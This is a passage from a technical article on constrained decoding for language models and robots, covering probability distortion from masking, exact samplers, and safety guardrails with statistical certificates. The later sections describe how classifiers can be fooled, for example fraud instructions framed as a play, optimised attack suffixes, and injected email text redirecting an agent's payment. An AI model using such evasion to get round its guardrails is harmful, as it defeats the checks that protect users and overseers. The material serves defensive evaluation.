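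The agent succeeded in all 13 domains, taking 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain on average. On the ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks and Scorpion solved 221. On three new domains, which the language model can't have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Much of LeanPlan's lead in the competition domains comes from the problem with the spanners. Without it, the totals would be 209 and 191. Scorpion also did better in four of the ten domains. But among the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. The proof covers tasks of any size, whereas a statistical guarantee would have been weakest on these larger tasks.

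The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. LeanPlan checks them before each search and rejects the task if a check fails, which happened three times in the 1,170 test tasks. The checks also found a mistake in the competition's training data, where one tile was both occupied by a robot and marked as clear.

### Why the proof does not transfer to free text

In these planning problems every action costs one, and a short formal description lists everything it can change. A proof of consistency can therefore go through the types of action and show that none lowers the heuristic by more than one. For the most probable text, the condition at each token is

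h(n) ≤ −ln P(token | n) + h(n′)

Here the cost comes from a neural network with billions of parameters. Proving the inequality for a useful h would require showing that the network never gives certain tokens too high a probability after any prefix. Without analysing the network, we know only that each probability is at most 1, so the remaining tokens might cost almost nothing, and zero is the only estimate sure to be admissible.

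A designer could change the model to get a better bound. If the decoder capped every probability at 0.9, each token would add at least 0.105 to the output's negative log probability, and three missing brackets would add at least 0.316. This lower bound is valid but weak, and the search would find the most probable output of a slightly different model. Lee and colleagues went further by designing their parser's model from the start so that part of its score gives a good bound.

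The method suits questions about the rule alone, such as how many tokens a prefix still needs. In the bracket language, the number of unclosed brackets is a consistent heuristic for the length of the shortest completion if every token is a single bracket. If the vocabulary also contains `)))`, one token can lower the count by three, so the heuristic is no longer consistent and Lean would reject the proof.

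Planning has a formal goal, so the optimal way to reach it is well defined, and a heuristic can be right or wrong about it. There is no such definition of a helpful or truthful answer in free text. Even in planning, an optimal plan can be unsafe in the real system if the formal model is inaccurate, as Pereira and colleagues warn.

### A learned guide inside a proved bound

A decoder can use a learned estimate and still keep a guarantee if the estimate doesn't determine when the search stops. Focal search, an older method that *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) develops further, does this. It calculates f with an admissible heuristic, which can simply be zero, and uses the lowest f on the list as a lower bound on the cost of the best output. It then uses the learned estimate to choose any item on the list whose f is at most w times that bound. The cost of the output is therefore at most w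 times the optimum, however bad the estimate is.

In the example with outputs x and y, when w = 2.5 and the admissible heuristic is zero, the lowest f is initially 0.511, for x. The guide may therefore choose anything with f up to 1.277, including y at 0.916. A good guide chooses y and then its finished output, which has f = 1.022. A bad guide chooses x, whose finished output has f = 2.813. The lowest f is then 0.916 and the limit 2.291, so the search can't return that output and has to extend y. It then returns the better output, at 1.022. The bad guide adds one step, whereas the bad heuristic in ordinary A* led to the wrong output.

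However, the search cannot stop until the lower bound rises, and the bound can stay unchanged for a long time while the guide directs the search elsewhere. *Probabilistic Focal Search* therefore chooses at random between following the guide and extending the item with the lowest f. On sliding-tile puzzles and route-planning problems where the bound had been stuck, this cut the number of states explored by about 90% or more. It helped less where the bound was already rising steadily.

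The search remains impractical for text with many equally good continuations. Suppose a model always divides its probability evenly between two tokens, and every permitted output has 100 tokens. With w = 1.2 and an admissible heuristic of zero, the search has to extend every prefix of up to 83 tokens, about 10²⁵ in total, before it may return anything. Predictable text requires far less search. For a 100-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.9, the search with w = 1.2 has to extend at most about 6,500 prefixes at each length to raise the bound far enough, compared with 38,000 for exact search.

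## What masking does to the model's probabilities

A decoder that samples, unlike one that searches for the best output, should return each permitted output as often as it would appear if we sampled from the model and discarded every forbidden output. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this goal in terms of ratios. If one permitted output is 15 times as probable as another under the model, it should still be 15 times as probable under the constrained decoder. Masking usually changes these ratios, even with an exact monitor.

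### Where the distortion comes from

In Alpay and Senturk's example, the rule permits only "a" and "ba". The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, a ratio of 15 to 1. Rescaled to add up to one, these probabilities are 0.9375 and 0.0625.

A masked decoder returns "a" with probability 0.6 and "ba" with probability 0.4, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. After `b`, the mask removes a second `b`, which had probability 0.99, and rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1. This rescaling discards the information that `a` was very unlikely to follow `b`.

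A formula from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, gives the size of the effect for any output x:

P_masked(x) = P(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t on the way to x. For "ba", the only Zₜ below 1 is 0.01, so the probability of "ba" rises from 0.004 to 0.4. For "a", it is 0.1, so the probability of "a" rises from 0.06 to 0.6. Masking therefore raises an output's probability by a larger factor when it removes more probability on the way to that output.

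The effect can occur even when all of the model's possible outputs are equally likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, which writes five binary digits and so has 32 possible results. The rule permits 00000 and the 16 results that begin with 1. Each of these 17 results should have probability 1/17, but masking returns 00000 half the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the main model to check.

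### The exact correction

To remove the distortion, a decoder has to multiply each token's probability by the completion probability after that token. If h(n) is the completion probability of prefix n, the correct probability of the next token v is

P(v | n) × h(nv) / h(n)

In the two-output example, h is 0.1 after `a`, 0.01 after `b` and 0.064 at the start. The correct probability of `b` is therefore 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625. A masked decoder in effect uses the same formula but replaces every positive completion probability with 1.

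Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is exact at a given step only if all allowed tokens have the same completion probability. They also prove that if the largest completion probability is Γ times the smallest, masking changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most √(½ ln Γ). For Γ = 1.1, this bound is 0.22. In the example, Γ is 10 and the bound is 1.07, which is useless because no probability can change by more than 1. The actual change was 0.34.

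The amount of distortion therefore depends on the rule. Banning one rare word leaves nearly every completion probability close to 1, so masking changes little. Requiring an unusual structure can make the completion probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Why the correction is hard to compute

Pachet and Roy prove that computing the total probability of the permitted outputs is #P-hard by reusing the model from their proof about the most probable output. This model generates m random bits as values for the variables of a logical formula, then stops immediately only if those values make the formula true.

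Suppose the rule permits only outputs of exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end token. These are the outputs whose bits make the formula true, and each has probability 1/2ᵐ. If five of the eight settings of three variables make the formula true, the permitted outputs have a total probability of 5/8. Multiplying the total by 2ᵐ gives the number of solutions, so computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

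A finite automaton can check this rule, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose next token may depend on everything it has written. If the next token depended only on which of a fixed number of states the model was in, one backward pass through the combined states of the model and the automaton would give the answer. Some rules are easy for any model. For example, the decoder can fix the first words of a text by starting from them. Fixing the last words, filling a gap or writing a line of exactly twelve syllables is hard in general.

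Rejection sampling avoids computing the total, but if only one setting of 50 variables makes the formula true, it needs about 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

### Training a model before rejecting

Rejection sampling is practical if the model already writes permitted outputs fairly often. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, train a copy of the model to do so and then reject any forbidden outputs that remain. Their method, GUARD, still needs the rejection step because training never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero.

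The main theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The ideal distribution is the original model's, restricted to permitted outputs and rescaled. The theorem states that

D(ideal, trained model) = D(ideal, returned outputs) − ln(acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both the distortion and the number of attempts. If the left side is 2, the trained model produces a permitted output at least 14% of the time, and the divergence of the returned outputs from the ideal is at most 2.

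In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". The original model succeeded about once in 435 attempts, and the trained copy succeeded 41.6% of the time. In another, GPT-2 had to write a happy last sentence for a story with a sad opening. Training raised its success rate, as judged by a classifier, from 0.5% to 30.6%. Training for the first task used 800,000 samples, and each later output takes about 430 fewer attempts. Counting only sampling, the attempts saved equal the samples used in training after roughly 1,850 outputs.

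Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, without any training, but it changed the texts much more than GUARD did. The word usually appeared near the beginning, and the texts resembled each other. On a measure of shared five-word sequences, where lower means more varied, the prompted texts scored 0.156, compared with 0.040 for GUARD's texts and 0.032 for the ideal distribution.

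### Learning from earlier samples

Grammar-aligned decoding, a 2024 method, learns completion probabilities as it generates. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary masked decoder and lowers its estimates whenever a sample shows that the mask removed probability.

In the two-output example, suppose ASAp's first sample is "a". ASAp then lowers its estimate after `a` from 1 to 0.1 but still uses 1 after `b`. The weights for the next sample are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so it chooses `b` 87% of the time, which is much worse than masking. Once it has also sampled "ba", both estimates are exact. A real grammar has far more prefixes, so ASAp can spend a long time with some estimates corrected and others not.

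Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They stopped after 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence would have taken too long. At that point, ASAp was further from the ideal distribution than plain masking on 11 of the 14.

Their own system, SHIM, does the learning in advance. It draws 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model and records, for every token, the state of the grammar's parser and whether the finished output was grammatical. A small model then learns to predict the completion probability from this information, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. The averages over the 14 grammars were:

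| Method | Divergence from the ideal | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with SynCode | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The logistic version was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending. But these divergences may understate the distortion, because the researchers compared only permitted outputs that the unconstrained model had produced in 1,000 samples, and rescaled each method's probabilities over that set. The test does not measure how often a method returns other outputs, including the improbable ones that masking tends to favour.

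The logistic version was closer to the ideal than masking on three of four database queries, but further from it on the one that joined two tables. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

SHIM's predictions can be wrong, because two prefixes with the same parser state may have very different completion probabilities. But Alpay and Senturk prove that any learned adjustment preserves soundness as long as the mask still removes every disallowed token.

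Two successors to ASAp aim for the exact distribution. Parys and colleagues' sampler records dead ends so that it rejects fewer attempts over time. The method in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts with a permitted output and repeatedly proposes replacements, accepting or rejecting each one so that every output appears with the right frequency in the long run. In a small timing test by Özgü and colleagues, Parys and colleagues' sampler took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return a permitted output and still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. The replacement method was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM.

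### Running many candidates at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, which several groups had applied to language models by 2025, runs many masked decoders in parallel and gives each a weight. Masking divides an output's probability by the product of the factors Zₜ, so weighting the output by that product cancels the distortion.

Suppose the algorithm runs the two-output example with 1,000 candidates. About 600 start with `a` and 400 with `b`. At the next step, each candidate in the first group gets weight 0.1 and each in the second gets 0.01, so the groups have total weights of 60 and 4. The algorithm then draws a new set of 1,000 candidates in proportion to these weights. About 94% of them are "a" and 6% are "ba", which are the correct proportions.

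With one candidate, this is ordinary masking. More candidates bring the result closer to the ideal, but the number needed can be very large. If the mask removes nothing until the last few tokens, the weights stay equal until then, and nearly all the candidates may already contain a wrong token. According to *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, these methods generally have no guarantee of reaching a chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

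### Estimating completion with a simpler model

A hidden Markov model generates text from a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Its text is poor, but one backward pass gives its completion probabilities, which are the probabilities that the rest of the text will satisfy the constraint. Ctrl-G, a 2024 system, trains a hidden Markov model on samples from the language model, then multiplies the language model's token probabilities by the hidden Markov model's completion probabilities.

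Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, which follows a single path through its states and can be enormous. Suppose the 20th token from the end must be one of several keywords. The text could end at any point, so the automaton's state has to record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. A nondeterministic automaton needs only about 20 states because it can follow several paths at once, starting a new one at each keyword to check whether exactly 19 more tokens follow.

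*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* introduced NFA-LM in September 2026. The system works directly with nondeterministic automata. It goes backwards from the end of the text, stores random samples of the permitted endings for each state, and uses the samples to estimate the total probability of all permitted endings from that state. An ending may fit several paths, so the system puts the states in a fixed order and counts each ending only once, on the first path it fits.

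The paper tests 500 rules about keywords, with outputs of up to 64 tokens and a time limit of 256 seconds. The results for Gemma-4-E2B were:

| Method | Rules satisfied | Average seconds | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the prompt | 227 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Masking with XGrammar | 500 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

One rule required the word "uses" to appear on both sides of "and". With XGrammar, the model wrote a sensible sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated the word "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit. The mask allowed it to put off meeting the requirement until almost no tokens were left. With NFA-LM, the model wrote two ordinary clauses joined by "and", with "uses" in each.

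GPT-5.6 Luna scored quality only for outputs that satisfied the rule. Ctrl-G's slightly higher score is more likely due to its having finished mainly the smaller rules than to its exact calculation. The paper gives the second reason, but NFA-LM's estimates were within 0.32% of the exact values wherever the researchers could check them. The prompts for the three constrained methods didn't mention the rule, which may explain part of XGrammar's low score.

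NFA-LM also has a theorem that, with high probability, its output distribution differs from the one given by exact hidden Markov calculations by at most nε, where n is the number of tokens and ε is the allowed relative error. In the tested settings, n = 64 and ε = 0.1, so the limit is 6.4. The measure of difference never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in these settings, although the measured errors were much smaller. The theorem also doesn't cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model.

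### Permitted outputs from bad estimates

NFA-LM is sound regardless of the quality of its hidden Markov model. The proof, in Lemma 13 of the paper, uses the exact test described earlier, which gives zero weight to any last token that would produce a forbidden output.

If the estimates in the two-output example were 0.001 after `a` and 0.9 after `b`, the weights would be 0.0006 and 0.36, and the decoder would return "ba" 99.8% of the time. This is far worse than masking, although "ba" is still a permitted output.

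The lemma applies only if at least one token has a positive weight at every step. This condition can fail when the hidden Markov model gives the text so far a probability of zero, or when too many sampling runs fail, since the system counts a failed run as an estimate of zero. The lemma then no longer applies, and the paper's analysis lets "an arbitrary fixed rule" choose the next token, so the output may be forbidden.

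A safer implementation would either report failure or ignore the estimates for that step and sample from the tokens that the automaton still allows within the remaining length. The second option keeps the decoder sound and lets it continue, but it brings back the distortion of ordinary masking.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the rule permits, as long as the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. The formula for masked probabilities divides the answer's original probability by the factors Zₜ, and dividing by factors that are at most 1 can't lower it.

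The experiments also included models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It first reasoned without constraints, then used that same reasoning to answer both with and without them. Requiring JSON with exactly four letters in the answer raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Across the letter tasks, most of the benefit came from the required number of letters, not from the format.

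Models often did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6% that way, compared with 86.9% when it reasoned freely and a second step extracted the answer under constraints. Qwen3-8B, however, did better inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the prompts and formats. Constraints on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics problems but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a competition test by 6.6%.

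*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) identifies the mask as the cause instead, describing a cumulative "projection tax" that grows as the mask removes more probability. It proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in its context. On school mathematics problems with a strict JSON format, this raised accuracy from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.36% to 73.92% for one with 1.5 billion.

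These gains don't show that masking caused the errors, because a draft also lets the model reason before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two effects better by keeping the reasoning fixed, but they used only simple formats. They also cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model can solve fewer kinds of problem if it must choose from a finite set of outputs without reasoning first. Both explanations support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer.

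### Why improbable outputs matter for safety

The proof that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer also shows that it can't lower the chance of any wrong answer the rule permits. Suppose "a" is the right answer in the two-output example and "ba" is wrong. Without constraints, the model returns "a" 6% of the time and "ba" 0.4% of the time. The other 93.6% of its outputs are forbidden, which a program can detect. With masking, the model is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, and every answer passes the format check.

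This may be a bad tradeoff for software that acts on the answer. Before masking, about 94% of the answers that passed the check were correct, and afterwards only 60% were. Exact conditioning would restore the 94%, so correcting the distortion would make the system safer in this case.

Correcting the distortion doesn't help if all the permitted outputs are improbable. Suppose an agent must answer "approve" or "deny", but the model gives probability 0.97 to asking for more information, 0.02 to "approve" and 0.01 to "deny". Masking and exact conditioning both return "approve" two times in three. Both preserve the relative probabilities of the two answers, but without the constraint the model would have given either answer only 3% of the time. The rule should also have allowed the agent to ask for more information.

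A decoder can detect many such cases with almost no extra computation, because it already computes the factors Zₜ when it rescales the probabilities. In the agent example, the factor is 0.03, which could trigger a review before the agent acts. This warning isn't reliable by itself, because a low factor may mean only that the model put most of its probability on a polite opening sentence instead of a bracket. There is also no warning when the model gives high probability to a wrong output that the format permits.

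## Checks that rest on a classifier or a model of the world

For most of the rules so far, a program such as a parser or a compiler can test a finished output exactly, but no program can test exactly whether an output is harmful. Some outputs are actions instead of text, and whether a robot stays out of a room depends on where it actually goes. In these cases, a developer has to use an estimate from a trained classifier or a model of how the robot moves.

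The soundness proof still holds after this replacement, but its conclusion changes. In Nagy and colleagues' general algorithm, the decoder returns only texts that pass the final test. If that test is a classifier that accepts every text with a risk score below 0.5, the proof shows only that the decoder never returns a text the classifier scores at 0.5 or above. Suppose the model writes instructions for a fraud as a scene in a play, and the classifier therefore gives them a score of 0.02. The decoder may return the scene without contradicting the theorem.

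Retrying makes the classifier's mistakes more common in the output. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes 90% of a model's answers harmful, and the classifier accepts 5% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones, so a decoder that retries until the classifier accepts an answer returns a harmful one 32% of the time.

### Rewriting one claim at a time

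Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, combine a decoder of this kind with a statistical certificate. Their classifier, or guardrail model, gives a probability to "safe" and to each of several unsafe categories, such as violence. The decoder works as follows:

1. The model writes until a token that could end a claim, such as a full stop, becomes likely enough and the claim has reached a minimum length.
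2. The guardrail scores the text so far. The decoder takes the probability of "safe" and subtracts that of the most likely unsafe category.
3. If the difference is no higher than a threshold, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes it again.
4. If the decoder makes too little progress, it disturbs the model's stored internal state, for example with random noise, to get more varied text.

The paper's formula doesn't match its description of the threshold, in which 1 is the strictest setting and 0 means no intervention. The difference between the estimated probabilities that a claim is safe and that it is unsafe can never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 would reject every claim. A threshold of 0 would still reject any claim judged at least as likely to be unsafe as safe. The published algorithm also stops at a fixed length, so it can return an unfinished final claim that the guardrail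 never checked.

One of the paper's theorems states that, without the disturbance in step 4, the decoder returns each acceptable text with the right probability, as rejection sampling would. It assumes that a text is unacceptable whenever the guardrail rejects its beginning. (This can fail, since a text may open with a conspiracy theory and go on to refute it.)

Even with this assumption, a small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the model begins with claim A or claim B, each with probability 0.5, and the guardrail accepts both. The guardrail then accepts the second claim 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Rejection sampling would return a text beginning with A 90% of the time. But the decoder rewrites only the second claim, so it returns a text beginning with A half the time. Masking causes the same distortion with tokens. The proof fails because it inserts the overall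 rescaling factor without deriving it from the algorithm.

### From a sample to a certificate

The certificate doesn't depend on that theorem. It gives an upper limit on the average risk score for future prompts, where the score is 1 minus the guardrail's probability of "safe". The developer runs the decoder on a set of calibration prompts and calculates the limit from the resulting scores.

In the simplest case, each output is either harmful or harmless. Suppose a decoder produces 300 outputs and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs were 1%, the chance that all 300 would be harmless is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If 3 of the 300 outputs were harmful, the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

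C-SafeGen's scores can be any number from 0 to 1, so it calculates two standard upper limits on the average score and uses the lower one. If the average score on 500 calibration prompts is 0.05, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.075. The developer chooses the confidence level. At 95%, at most one calibration set in twenty would give a limit that is too low. The calculation assumes that the calibration prompts and the future prompts are independent draws from the same source. The proof in the appendix covers only the average score, although the theorem's formula looks like a limit on the score of each output.

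A developer who tests many settings on the same prompts may find one that looks safe by luck. A second theorem corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the settings. With 20 settings, each must pass at 99.75% confidence, and 300 harmless outputs then support an upper limit of 2% on the rate of harmful outputs, instead of 1%.

Kang and colleagues tested the decoder on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. The prompts came from two sets of harmful requests, with added text that an attack program had optimised to get past the models' safety training. For a target of 0.10, the average risk stayed below the target in every setting. The decoder also had the lowest average risk of the methods compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when it reused the guardrail's earlier computations. Choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than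 40 seconds.

The guardrail that decided which claims to rewrite also scored the results, so the experiment shows that the decoder can satisfy the guardrail, but not how many harmful texts the guardrail missed. According to the paper, the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier and may be invalidated by new kinds of attack.

A certificate can cover a guardrail's mistakes if the labels come from a source other than the guardrail. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use a general-purpose language model as the guardrail and choose the instructions that tell it what to block. They test each candidate set of instructions on labelled attacks and keep only those whose missed-attack rate is below a chosen limit with high confidence. From these, they choose the set that lets through the most harmless requests.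 The labelled tests are stronger evidence about the guardrail than its own scores, but a low missed-attack rate doesn't by itself make harmful outputs rare. In the example with retries, the missed-attack rate was only 5%, but 32% of the returned answers were harmful.

### Why a low average is not "never"

An average score of 0.075 could mean that every output scores 0.075, or that 7.5% of outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. In the second case, a million outputs would include 75,000 that the guardrail rates as certainly unsafe. More testing can lower the limit but never bring it to zero. At 95% confidence, n harmless outputs in a row limit the rate of harmful outputs to about 3/n, so even a million of them are consistent with a rate of three per million, while a correct mask allows none for any prompt.

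An average can also hide failures that are concentrated where they do the most damage. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read untrusted text, such as emails, and fill in the fields of a tool call. An email may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but it should not change the account that receives a payment. A detector scores how strongly the untrusted text seems to have influenced each field, and the system allows fields that score below a threshold.

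To set the threshold, the researchers use conformal risk control, a standard method that needs only calibration data. It chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(violations allowed in the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget

where n is the number of calibration fields. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next field is a violation too. With 199 fields and a budget of 2%, the threshold may let through three violations, because 4/200 is 2%. The chance of letting through a violation in the next field is then at most 2%, averaged over possible calibration sets. This requires the old and new fields to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

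In the tests, fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation fell on these fields, a violation budget of 1% across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a system with an overall budget of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every recipient-type field that was attacked.

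Giving each kind of field its own threshold solves this problem if there is enough data. With n examples, the formula can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 1% needs at least 99 examples. The researchers had at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool these with other high-risk fields.

If a model's error rate is above the limit, no threshold can meet the limit without refusing some requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share of refusals. If 24 of 100 outputs are wrong and the limit is 10%, the system has to refuse at least 15.6% of requests, even if it can identify the wrong outputs perfectly. Kotte also tested thresholds on data from a different source than the calibration data. In 16 cases the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit, and in 14 of those the error rate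 among the outputs that weren't refused was still above it. Attackers deliberately create such a change when they invent a new kind of prompt.

### A safety budget for every response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm of each response separately, which is stronger than limiting the average. With an average limit of 10, half the responses could have a harm of 20 if the other half had none.

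InferenceGuard uses a trained cost model to score the harm in each part of a response as it is generated, and subtracts each new cost from a safety budget. If the budget is 10 and three successive parts cost 4, 3 and 5, the remaining budget is 6, then 3, then −2. The full formula also discounts later costs. In the theory, the response's cost becomes infinite once the budget is used up.

This infinite cost makes the main proof short. If a way of choosing tokens could produce an over-budget response with any positive probability, its expected cost would be infinite. So a method with finite expected cost produces over-budget responses with probability zero, which means it stays within budget "almost surely". With a limit on length, there are only finitely many possible responses, so here "almost surely" means "never".

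The result assumes that at least one way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost and that the decoder uses the best one. Even then, "safe" means only that the total cost, as measured by the cost model, stays within the budget.

The system that Ji and colleagues tested approximates this ideal. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and uses beam search, typically sampling 128 continuations of 32 tokens and keeping the best quarter. In one version, a second trained model, the critic, predicts from the language model's internal state whether the budget will last until the end of the response. If no continuation looks safe, the decoder samples once more, avoiding the tokens from the failed attempts. If that also fails, it continues anyway, and it returns the best response it found even if all of them are over budget.

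| Language model | Decoder | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Ordinary sampling | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| | InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 65 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Ordinary sampling | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| | InferenceGuard without critic | 99.7% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

Beaver, unlike Alpaca, had already received safety training. The theorem covers an optimal policy, but the experiment used a limited search, so the 9% of Alpaca's responses that went over budget don't contradict it. A final check that replaces any over-budget response with a fixed refusal would keep every returned response within budget, provided the refusal is also within budget.

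As with C-SafeGen, the model that guided the search also scored the results. A good score can mean little. When one competing method used the cost model to choose Beaver's tokens, 98.4% of responses were within budget, but their average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the paper's sample answers are barely grammatical. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, yet most of the average costs in the results are below zero. If harmless text can have a negative cost, it can restore budget that harmful text has used.

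### Predicting where a robot will be

Some robot navigation systems use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose the next action as a token from a short list, such as "move forward" or "turn". The same action can be safe in one place and unsafe in another, so a decoder that enforces a rule about forbidden areas has to predict where each action would take the robot.

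In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. They test four rules: never enter certain areas, always stay within certain areas, stay out of one area until the robot has visited another, and never return to an area after leaving it. All four are "never" rules in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce them by blocking actions.

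For each possible action, a simple motion model predicts the robot's next position from its current position and direction. The hard variant of SafeDec masks any action whose predicted path breaks the rule. Suppose a step forward covers 20 centimetres and a forbidden area is 15 centimetres ahead. The mask then removes "move forward" but leaves "turn", which keeps the robot where it is. Because the robot can always turn on the spot, it can't reach a dead end when the forbidden areas are fixed. A vehicle that needs several metres to brake could reach one, as could a robot near a moving obstacle.

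The soft variant makes unsafe actions less likely without removing them. A number r measures how well the predicted position satisfies the rule. For example, r can be the distance from the forbidden area, counted as negative inside it. The method adds β × e^(αr) to the action's score before the softmax, where α and β control the strength of the effect. Suppose moving forward has probability 0.8 and r = −0.1, while turning has probability 0.2 and r = 0.5. With α = 1 and β = 2, the probability of moving forward falls to 0.47. The robot may still enter the forbidden area, but it can also take an action that the motion model wrongly classifies as unsafe.

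The researchers tested three navigation systems in simulated homes, with about 200 runs for each combination of system, rule and decoder. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the systems and rules:

| Decoder | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68–84% | 79–82.5% |
| Default action replaces an unsafe one | 100% | 66.5–78.5% |
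| SafeDec, hard | 100% | 67.5–81% |
| SafeDec, soft | 80–96% | 71.5–83.5% |

In 68% to 78% of runs, the unconstrained systems followed the rule about staying within certain areas. The simple method in the second row, which usually makes the robot turn on the spot, was as safe as the hard variant because both rely on the same kind of prediction. With masking, the robot completed its task 0.5 to 5 percentage points more often than with the simple method because it could choose the best of the remaining actions.

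The project's web page, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, describes the hard variant's guarantee as "provable compliance under the assumed dynamics". The guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of the robot's current position. If the motion model predicts that the robot will stop one centimetre outside a forbidden area, an error of two centimetres can put it inside. The formula checks only the position after each step, so the robot could cut across a corner of the area between two permitted positions.

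Kapoor and colleagues tested how much compliance depends on accurate prediction by adding random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree to each step. Compliance fell only slightly. A designer who knows the largest possible error can restore the guarantee for the position after each step by enlarging every forbidden area by that amount. A learned motion model may have no known maximum error, and then enlarging the areas can only make violations less likely.

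On a separate benchmark about fragile and dangerous objects, the hard variant reduced one system's measured safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 and another's from 0.192 to 0.115. The rules were the researchers' own approximation of what the benchmark penalises, so obeying them didn't bring the safety cost to zero.

### Rules about recorded actions

A software agent's tool calls are easier to check than a robot's movements because the program that carries them out can record each one exactly. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) use such records to control Autogrammar, an agent built at Amazon Web Services. Autogrammar learns the grammar of a specialised query language from documentation and from logs of valid and invalid queries. At each step, a language model chooses a tool,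 for instance to propose a grammar, test it or add a training example.

The developers write the rules for these choices in linear temporal logic. Under one rule, an agent that has tested a grammar may not test it again until it has added or removed a training example. If the model chooses a call that would break a rule, the program rejects the call and has the model choose again. The program needs no classifier or prediction to check this rule, because the rule refers only to the proposed call and the calls already recorded.

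The tools also guarantee that the agent can't train on the data reserved for the final test, whatever the model chooses, because none of them can read it. The rules against repeated work prevent some unproductive loops, but they can't ensure that the model makes a useful choice. In principle, it could keep proposing calls that the program rejects.

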